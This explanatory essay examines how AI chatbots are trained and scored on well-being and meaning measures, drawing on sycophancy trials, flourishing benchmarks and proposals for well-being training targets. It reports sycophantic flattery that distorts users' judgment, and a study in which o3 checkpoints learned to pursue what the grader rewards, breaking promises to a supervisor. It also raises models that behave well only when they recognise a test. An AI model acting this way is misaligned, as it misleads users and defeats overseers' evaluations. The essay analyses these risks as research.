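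A small change in weights can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply's combined score is 0.4 higher (0.8 − 0.4), but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.2 lower (0.6 − 0.8). A developer who added a meaning score to an existing mix of signals would face the same risk, even if that score had less than half the weight.

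OpenAI's checks failed too. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of the evaluations at that stage specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups. The testers' impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to a held-out measure.

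In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they don't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

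### What flattery does to people's judgment

Randomized experiments give better evidence about what happens to users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 AI models endorsed what people had done 49 percent more often, on average, than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The community had blamed the writer in all of these cases, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

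The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked with a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved of their actions. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return.

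In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and telling people the reply came from an AI system did not reduce them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

A company that trained its chatbot on quality ratings or return visits would therefore favour the flattering version, which left people less willing to reconcile. However, the comparison chatbot criticized people, so Cheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They had wanted a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

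A meaning scale might not have detected the problem either. A man who becomes certain that he was right to stop speaking to his brother may feel that he understands his life better, and two of the five presence items are about understanding. Friends or relatives would be more likely to notice the harm.

### Weeks of conversation

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattery with neutral replies over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. A second model removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

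People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral version did, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also reported feeling better after each conversation. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. The two groups' emotional well-being did not differ.

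The fall in social satisfaction looks like a response shift. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic one, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41 percent of the fall in satisfaction. Their friends had probably not changed, but people were now comparing them with a chatbot that agreed with everything. This is hard to dismiss as an error in the answers, because a person who finds her friends disappointing by comparison may enjoy their company less.

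In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People's first reactions can also overstate how much they will like a chatbot later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made it warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk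 to 4 points. Yet people were sadder about parting from the warmer versions, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

People liked moderately warm versions of the chatbot best, so training on first impressions would probably not make it as effusive as possible. But Kirk and colleagues conclude that such training would overestimate how much people approve of warmth in the long run.

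Advice may do little for people's well-being even when they follow it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. More than 60 percent followed advice even when the stakes were high.

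The researchers combined ten measures, including questions on mood, sleep and social life, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more willing to change their lives in the first place.

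A developer who counted followed advice as proof of benefit would have judged GPT-4o very successful. But one short conversation is a weak test of a chatbot's possible effects over a year, and everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the result does not show that talking to one is useless. The combined score also doesn't show how any one part of well-being changed, and Luettgau and colleagues did not report separate results for the ONS well-being questions they included.

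### Chatbots that raise meaning scores

Other trials have found benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people reported being happier after five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics. In the trial of the Flourish app described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, loneliness fell faster over the semester among students with the app than among those without it.

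Schöne, Salecha and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training on a meaning scale, reported in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. They used psychological research to write instructions for four chatbots, which they tested on 2,922 people. One chatbot asked people to reflect on what gave their lives meaning, and another helped them retell their life as a "hero's journey". A third had them savour a good experience, and the fourth had them express gratitude to someone. All four raised meaning in life, life satisfaction and mood more than a control chatbot did.

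This shows that a chatbot can raise meaning scores without being trained on them. The gains were short-term, and it is unclear from the results how much of the improvement was real. Someone who has just retold her redundancy as a hero's trial still has that good story fresh in her mind when she answers the meaning questions. The story may help her for years or fade within days. The conversations also made people more interested in seeing a human therapist, which is encouraging because a chatbot would be unlikely to have that effect if it only told people their lives were fine.

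Schöne and colleagues chose their exercises because earlier research supported them. They did not train the chatbots to raise the scores, so their experiment does not show what such training would do.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A chatbot in training might also learn to aim at the measure itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not gone through safety training. The versions were saved at different points of its reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards.

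To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The figures show how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
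|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader, the results changed little over the run. The researchers used documents because a capable model that reads about the grader in its instructions may recognize that it is being tested and act differently.

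These were coding tasks, so the experiment does not show that a coaching chatbot would behave the same way. If it did, and a company trained it on meaning scores, it might not need months of trial and error to find that talk of a "clear sense of purpose" raises the score, because the MLQ's statements are public and are probably in its training data. It could also target a held-out measure if it learned that the company was using one.

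A developer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of a coaching chatbot that its grader uses the MLQ, and another that its grader asks users' friends. If the first copy talked about purpose while the second urged users to call their friends, the developer would know that the measure was shaping the advice more than the users' needs were.

### Would a delayed meaning score do better?

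A meaning scale that users filled in weeks later would avoid some of the faults of likes and thumbs-up ratings. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery made people feel better after each conversation but did not improve their emotional well-being over the whole period. A developer who trained on a later measure would have had no reason to choose flattery, or to choose the warm chatbots that people in the study by Kirk and colleagues liked at first.

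But in both studies the researchers fixed the chatbot's manner in advance, and nobody searched for a style of conversation that would raise the later scores. Training a chatbot to raise those scores would involve such a search, and it might find a style no researcher had thought of, such as going over a user's "life story" every week until she answered the questionnaire from memory. The trials show that ordinary flattery does not raise delayed well-being scores, but they cannot rule out other ways of raising them without improving people's lives. They also used models from 2024, which may have been less skilled at influencing people than current ones.

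Waiting for answers would also limit how hard a company could optimize. If each new version changed meaning scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, the company would need thousands of users and several weeks to compare two versions, and might make a dozen comparisons in a year. So few comparisons would put fairly little optimization pressure on the scale. But the company could compare versions much faster by training a model to predict the later score from the first day's conversation. It would then be optimizing a quick signal again, as Facebook did when it ranked posts by predicted comments, and could expect similar problems.

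## How AI systems are scored on meaning and flourishing

Researchers judge an AI system's effect on human flourishing mainly by grading what it writes or by asking its users about their lives. Suppose a man who has just retired asks a chatbot what to do with his days. A grader can score the reply within seconds, for instance by whether it suggests a practical step. A researcher who surveys the man six months later can find out whether he feels his life has a purpose, but not how much the reply affected that feeling.

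### Turning survey items into grading criteria

The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes a score for meaning and purpose. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 28 language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from VanderWeele's work on flourishing. He considers a religious community one path to flourishing rather than a part of it. The team added faith because the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, had found that people with ties to an active church tend to flourish more.

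In VanderWeele's questionnaire, people rate how well they understand their purpose in life. Hilliard and colleagues used this item to define the meaning dimension, then graded how well each model's answers supported it. A high score means a model's answers meet the team's criteria. Because nobody rated their own life, the score doesn't show whether people who read the answers would find life more meaningful.

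About 215 of the 1,229 questions concern meaning. Roughly 155 of these are philosophy questions from MMLU, a standard test of what language models know. For the other 60, a language model rewrote philosophy questions as requests for life advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of questions mainly reflects which datasets were available.

A judge model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, grades the advice by playing an expert and answering up to 25 yes-or-no questions, including whether the reply is actionable. Each answer adds or subtracts points, and a reply that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100. Totals below zero count as zero, so a useless reply can score the same as a harmful one. The judge for each dimension also grades replies on other subjects if they seem relevant. For example, if a model advises someone to discuss retirement savings with their family, the reply can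 count towards relationships as well as finances.

A model's meaning score is the geometric mean of three results, which is the cube root of their product.

| Model | Philosophy questions | Advice about meaning | Meaning in other replies | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 | 71 | 62 | 67 |
| o3 | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 62 | 60 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 64 | 57 | 50 |

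OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72 out of 100. Meaning scores averaged 56, and none was above 67. The judge rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's advice about meaning higher than o3's, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, finished 16 points behind o3 on meaning, mostly because it answered fewer philosophy questions correctly. If o3 had given the same advice but answered 90 percent of the philosophy questions correctly, its meaning score would have risen from 66 to 72.

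Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment with flourishing, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They ran the benchmark once on each model, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. One of the judges was an OpenAI model, and they say research is divided on whether judge models favour models from their own family.

A later paper, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), cites the benchmark and uses an explicitly Christian standard. A grader applying that standard might disagree with a secular grader about a reply that told the retired man to decide for himself what his life was for. A questionnaire such as the MLQ lets him decide what counts as meaning, but anyone who grades text has to decide what good advice about meaning looks like.

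### How much balance the average enforces

Hilliard and colleagues also use a geometric mean to combine the seven dimensions, so that a strong result in one cannot hide a weak result in another. In practice the penalty is mild. A model with six scores of 90 and one of 30 has an ordinary average of 81.4. Its geometric mean is

(90⁶ × 30)^(1/7) = 76.9

so the imbalance costs it only 4.5 points. For o3, which scored 43 on faith, the geometric mean was less than two points below the ordinary average.

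The geometric mean penalizes a low score severely only when that score is near zero. If the seventh score were 1 instead of 30, the mean would fall to 47.3. But each dimension's score combines averages over many replies, so a model that gave harmful advice to one in ten people who asked about meaning could still have a respectable meaning score.

The formula also rewards improvement most on a model's weakest dimensions. An extra point on a dimension where a model scores 30 raises the overall score about three times as much as an extra point where it scores 90. Faith was the weakest dimension for every model, with an average score of 35. o3 scored only 25 when the faith judge graded its replies to questions about other subjects. Doubling this to 50 would raise o3's overall score from 72 to 74. A developer competing on the benchmark would therefore have a reason to make its model talk more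 about faith in conversations about money or health, whether or not users wanted it.

### Conversations with simulated users

ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whole conversations instead of single replies. Its 809 metrics are drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. Each metric is an observable behaviour, and 460 of these behaviours are good and 349 bad. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, which gives six scenarios. Testing ten models therefore takes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

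A second language model plays the user, who has a hidden goal and puts pressure on the tested model at set moments. A judge model then reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a conversation in which a model first helped a user weigh a job offer, then gave in to pressure for a definite answer and told the user to turn the offer down. Testing only the first reply would have missed this.

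Agency & Purpose is the part of ImpactBench closest to meaning. Models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 percent of these tests and avoided the undesired behaviour in 43.9 percent, making it one of their weakest areas. But respecting someone's choices is different from helping them find life meaningful. A chatbot could do well on agency by leaving every decision to a student who sees no point in her degree, even if she still saw no point in it afterwards.

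Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the judge against outside experts, whose majority view matched the judge's in 83.3 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 metrics, and they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. When experts disagree this much about whether a chatbot has behaved well, matching their majority view is weak evidence that the judge is right.

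Models' rankings also depended on how the researchers weighted the benchmarks, and some neighbouring models changed places. MIT Media Lab does not name a single best model. It reports good and bad behaviour separately, so a chatbot could not score well on both by refusing to discuss anything personal. It would avoid many of the bad behaviours but fail many tests of the good ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted grading criteria. These criteria assess the quality of a model's support, so a good score does not measure anyone's mental health or how meaningful they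 find life.

Developers already publish scores of this kind. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported results on HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark for health conversations. The paper compared 20 models on the 610 conversations related to mental health and found the leading ones statistically tied. If a company picked the highest-scoring of several tied versions of its model, its choice would mostly reflect chance.

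### What Anthropic asked its users

In its December 2026 study, Anthropic asked Claude users about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, but not about meaning in life. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. Meeting these needs may well make life more meaningful, but a person can have all three and still wonder what their life is for.

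Anthropic (2026) did ask about meaning in a separate survey for its Economic Index, but only as part of people's expectations about work. Respondents who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about its effects on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. Enthusiasm about AI may explain both their optimism and their heavy automation.

Capability was the only one of the four well-being scores to change significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Participants' agreement that they were building new knowledge and skills fell most, by 0.12 points. Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27, three times the average fall. Anthropic points out that many young people start a course or a new job in September, when almost anyone might feel less capable.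 The study had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, and it did not test anyone's skills.

The fall could also come from initial elevation in the March answers. If a random group of users surveyed for the first time in September had also averaged 4.21, the fall among the returning users would probably have reflected little change in their lives.

Dropout makes the result harder to generalize. The fall of 0.09 compares the 624 people who answered both surveys, so it cannot come simply from confident people leaving the sample. But if average capability had risen by 0.04 points among the 1,568 who did not return, the average for the whole original group would not have fallen. People who had given up on Claude might also have been less willing to answer Anthropic's questions, and their lives could have gotten better or worse.

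Anthropic also interviewed 535 people about their abilities. Fifteen percent described a skill that had declined, such as writing code by hand or thinking independently, yet they did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what AI can do as part of what they can do, which would be a response shift. For example, a programmer might rate her capability 5 in March because she writes good code, and 5 again in September because she and Claude write good code together. Her score would not reflect the decline in her own skill, but it would be wrong only if capability means what she can do alone.

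The study's main finding is about what Anthropic calls intentionality, or how deliberately people use AI and how far they feel in control of it. 虎嗅网 reports that intentionality correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Time spent on Claude's chat service had almost no relationship with any of them. When Anthropic adjusted for some people's habit of rating everything favourably, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, but the other two remained fairly clear. The link with self-knowledge may partly be due to similar questions, since someone who says they use AI deliberately will probably also say they know their own mind.

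News coverage can present such correlations as causal. The headline of Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) states that how people use AI influences their well-being more than how long they use it. The study did not show this. As Anthropic itself suggests, people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI.

### What a control group can reveal

A randomized experiment can separate the effects of AI from the traits of the people who use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time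 socializing.

The effect on loneliness was small, and the evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.03). Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. But if the result holds up, it shows a gap in both kinds of evaluation. Anthropic's users rated their relationships similarly in March and September, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how much they used Claude's chat service. Without a comparison group, Anthropic could not tell whether these users would have felt closer to other people if they had stopped using AI.

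Grading ChatGPT's replies would not have revealed the effect. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet perfectly and still replace a conversation with a colleague, and a judge would find no fault in the reply.

### How developers could raise the scores

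If companies competed on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, the easiest ways to improve a score might have little to do with advice. Extra training in philosophy would raise the meaning score. Because the judge gives credit for actionable replies, a developer could also train a model to end every answer with a practical step. This might help the retired man, but a woman who asks what the point of anything is a week after her husband's funeral may need something other than a list of local clubs.

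MIT Media Lab invites companies to test their models on ImpactBench before release and track which behaviours improve. This is useful, but it also makes the benchmark a target. Its many metrics may not make it much harder to game, because judge models decide every result, and one habit that they rate highly could raise many scores at once. For example, a chatbot might learn to say "this is entirely your decision" before pushing a user towards one option. The metrics and transcripts are public, so outsiders can check the scores, but developers can also train on them.

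A model that had learned to score well might behave well only when it recognized a simulated user. Transluce, an independent research group, tried to make its simulated users more realistic for an evaluation of 77 model variants in August 2026, using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Transluce also studied how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. If the two behave differently, a company could get an excellent score for a version that few people use.

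User surveys have other weaknesses. Anthropic wrote the questions, chose the users and sells the product. An AI system interviewed the users, and Claude then rated 80 percent of them as positive about AI. Users who are fond of Claude might be reluctant to complain about AI to an AI interviewer, and Claude might interpret their answers generously. These weaknesses don't show that Anthropic's results are wrong, but if rival companies advertised results from similar surveys, outsiders would need to run the same questionnaire for all of them.

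Grading the text of conversations can catch some problems that users miss. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining users' judgment. For example, a user might send a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted it and later regret it. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what Claude had written. A survey straight after the conversation would therefore have missed many of these problems.

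### Do higher scores predict better lives?

A flourishing benchmark is a useful guide to people's lives only if users of high-scoring models do better than users of low-scoring ones. MIT Media Lab describes ImpactBench's metrics as "behavioral proxies" and says that linking them to real outcomes is an essential next step.

Anthropic's study allows a rough comparison between scoring a model's text and measuring its users' well-being. In spring, 8 percent of women's conversations with Claude contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6 percent of men's. By September, the figures had fallen to 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a large improvement in Claude's text. Yet the users who returned in September reported no significant improvement on any of the four well-being measures. Sycophancy was uncommon to begin with, so removing most of it may have had effects too small to detect. Still,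 a developer could not have assumed from the better text that users were better off.

Validation should start with whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, compared its synthetic patients' conversations to real ones between people and AI. To the researchers' knowledge, no mental health benchmark had done this before. Other benchmarks could do the same. If simulated users argue more, or reveal their problems sooner, than real people do, a model may learn to handle conversations that seldom happen.

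Researchers would then have to measure users' well-being. Comparing the users of ten existing models would be a weak test, because people choose their chatbots and the models differ in many ways besides their scores. With only ten models, the correlation between benchmark scores and users' well-being would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A better test would randomly assign people to two versions of one model that differ mainly in the graded behaviour, such as how often they leave decisions to the user. After several months, an independent team could give both groups the MLQ and ask the participants' friends for their own assessments.

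Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is a large trial, but a feasible one. The MIT Media Lab has already run a four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT with nearly 1,000 people, which tested how features such as the model's personality affected loneliness, dependence on the chatbot and contact with other people.

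One successful trial would not validate the benchmark permanently, because developers might then start training their models to score well on it. Suppose the trial shows that people find life more meaningful with a model that scores 70 on agency than with one that scores 50. A year later, after developers have competed on the benchmark, the leading model scores 95. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with the models that scored 95 and 70. If both groups of users reported the same level of meaning and their friends saw no difference, the extra 25 points would have brought users no benefit.

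## Proposals to train AI on well-being measures, and their safeguards

Some researchers want developers to use well-being measures both to train AI systems and to evaluate finished models. Their main argument is that chatbots are already trained to win users' immediate approval, and that this approval is a poor guide to what is good for people. None of the main proposals relies on a meaning-in-life scale alone, but several include meaning in a broader score.

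### A mode that users choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, call on AI companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. They would leave the ordinary chatbot as it is, because user approval works well as a target for tasks such as coding, where users can judge the result at once. It works less well for advice about people's lives, since people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things.

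Suppose a woman keeps asking a chatbot why a man she likes rarely answers her messages. "He's probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so a rater who sees one reply at a time would approve of each such reply. But after several weeks of them, she may still be putting off the conclusion that he isn't interested, which she could have reached in the first week.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals that could deal with this problem. The one that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for habits that psychological research links to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider the other person's view, and comforting her without endorsing her interpretation. A judge model could score a reply in seconds, but researchers would first have to check that these habits lead to better outcomes. Even then, training might break the link.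 A chatbot that had learned to ask "How might he see it?" in every reply would still score well after the question had stopped making users think.

A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts how things will turn out from the conversation so far. Training can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction, a method called potential-based shaping. For example, suppose the model first predicts that a user will score 4.8 on a later questionnaire. After three replies, its predictions are 5.0, 5.6 and 5.1, and her actual score turns out to be 5.2. The rewards are

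0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4

which is the actual score minus the first prediction. The predictions in between affect which reply gets the credit but cancel out of the total, so shaping does not change which behaviour is best overall. This holds only if the company collects the actual score. If it saved money by stopping at the last prediction, it would be training the chatbot to please the predictor. And since shaping preserves whatever target the company has chosen, it also preserves any reward for moving people's answers.

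The slowest signal to collect comes from comparing whole series of conversations and rewarding those that end in less regret or greater clarity. The company doesn't have to work out which reply helped, but it has to wait for the outcomes. Flattery can also reduce regret. In the sycophancy trials, it made people more certain that they had been right in a quarrel, which gives them less reason for regret.

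Anderson and colleagues suggest that later follow-ups use established scales such as the PERMA-Profiler, in which only three of the 15 core items concern meaning. They would keep helpfulness, truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions as separate targets, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

Anderson and colleagues also respond to several objections, including that long-term well-being is too hard to measure and that trying would encourage companies to monitor their users. They agree that measurement is difficult and want companies to collect as little data as possible, from volunteers. But they point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets no such scrutiny. This is a good argument against optimizing for engagement, but it does not show that optimizing for a well-being score would do less harm.

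Another objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. They acknowledge that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to audit them. The right to leave protects users who notice that something is wrong, but it offers less protection to someone who has gradually come to judge her life by the chatbot's standards, because the coaching is going well by those standards.

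### Positive alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues call more generally for "positive alignment", meaning AI that stays safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users and communities define for themselves. Most research on aligning AI with human interests tries to prevent harm, but a chatbot could obey every safety rule and still do a student's thinking for her whenever she got stuck. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the change they propose to one in psychology, which concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century before it began to study what makes lives go well.

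They hope that training AI towards good behaviour will also make faults such as sycophancy less likely, so that developers need not correct each fault after it has hurt someone. This is plausible but untested. Their main support is an analogy with studies in which positive psychology exercises also reduced psychiatric symptoms.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that people have authorized from goals that others set for them. But they leave open who has the right to define flourishing, and when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for her long-term good. A developer would have to settle both questions before choosing a training target.

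Some proposals include long studies of whether AI helps people grow or makes them dependent, along with earlier signs that predict the result. One such sign is whether a chatbot's help with one task teaches the user to do the next one alone. A student who solves next week's problems unaided has shown an ability that she could not have gained just by viewing herself more favourably. There is no similar test of whether she finds her life meaningful.

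### Return on Flourishing

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Keyun Ruan, Jonathan Teubner and John Bremen propose a much broader target. Their flourishing score, F, is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Meaning and purpose come under spiritual well-being, which they define broadly enough to include people with no religion. Return on Flourishing is the change in F divided by the resources spent, C:

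RoF = ΔF / C

A ratio like this favours cheap interventions. Suppose counselling costs £500 per person and raises F by 0.5 points, while an automated message costs a penny and leads people to answer 0.01 points more favourably. The counselling returns 0.001 points per pound and the message returns 1, so the message scores a thousand times higher.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen would also build flourishing into the objective that an AI system maximizes:

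R = αΠ + βF

Π stands for profit, engagement or another output, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, they want β to approach 1 so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal. This makes sense if the weights sum to 1. Suppose a change raises Π by 2 units and lowers F by 1. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, R rises by 1.4 and the system makes the change. If the weights are reversed, R falls by 0.4 and the system doesn't make the change. A higher β therefore protects flourishing from the pursuit of profit, but it also increases the reward for anything that raises the measured F, including distortion.

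The same paper sets out five conditions that an AI system should ordinarily meet before an organization approves or expands it:

1. Its overall Return on Flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under different weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change.
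5. The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative design.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but staff report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the five conditions, the company might have to redesign the work, for instance by giving staff more say in decisions.

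These conditions are hard to reconcile with the formula for R. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one dimension offset any loss in another, which the second and third conditions are meant to prevent. Maximizing R also favors raising F as high as possible. Yet Ruan, Teubner and Bremen write that Return on Flourishing should not operate "as an autonomous scalar objective" and is not a ready-made reward function. Nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial.

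The formula may describe a distant goal, with the conditions as rules to follow until then. Or a company could train a system on R and apply the conditions before releasing it. But if training had raised people's scores on all six dimensions, the system would easily pass the first three conditions. The fourth would help only if the alternative measures included some that training had not already raised.

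### Asking people what they value

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, proposes training AI on people's values instead of scores for how well their lives are going. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values by what people pay attention to when they choose, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second concern expresses a value.

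Researchers had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If people replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when they made similar choices. Some who began with a religious rule ended up wanting to help the girl find a mentor with more life experience. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, and 89 percent of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair.

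To train a chatbot, a developer would look up the value that ranks highest for a given situation and reward replies that follow it. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this makes training less likely to over-optimize any one value, because each applies only in its own context. They acknowledge that over-optimization could still happen within a context. A chatbot rewarded for helping people find mentors might suggest one in every reply, even to people who had just said they had nobody to ask.

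Nobody rates their own life in this scheme, so a chatbot isn't rewarded for changing such ratings. But AI can influence the values, since GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far a convincing story can sway people. The graph records opinions about how a chatbot should behave, so a developer would need other evidence of whether following those opinions made users' lives more meaningful.

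In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply similar ideas to markets and governments. They warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what a person wanted from what the system suggested and the person accepted. Yet they also propose an intermediary that would negotiate with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay each company according to its measured contribution to their flourishing. If the intermediary paid £10 for each point per user on a meaning scale, a company with a million users would earn £1 million by raising the average score by 0.1 points, however it did so. Edelman and colleagues list making such measurements resistant to manipulation as an open problem.

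### How weak the signal is

Any proposal that relies on people's later answers has to find small effects among large differences between people. If a trial compares two equal groups, the number of people it needs in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

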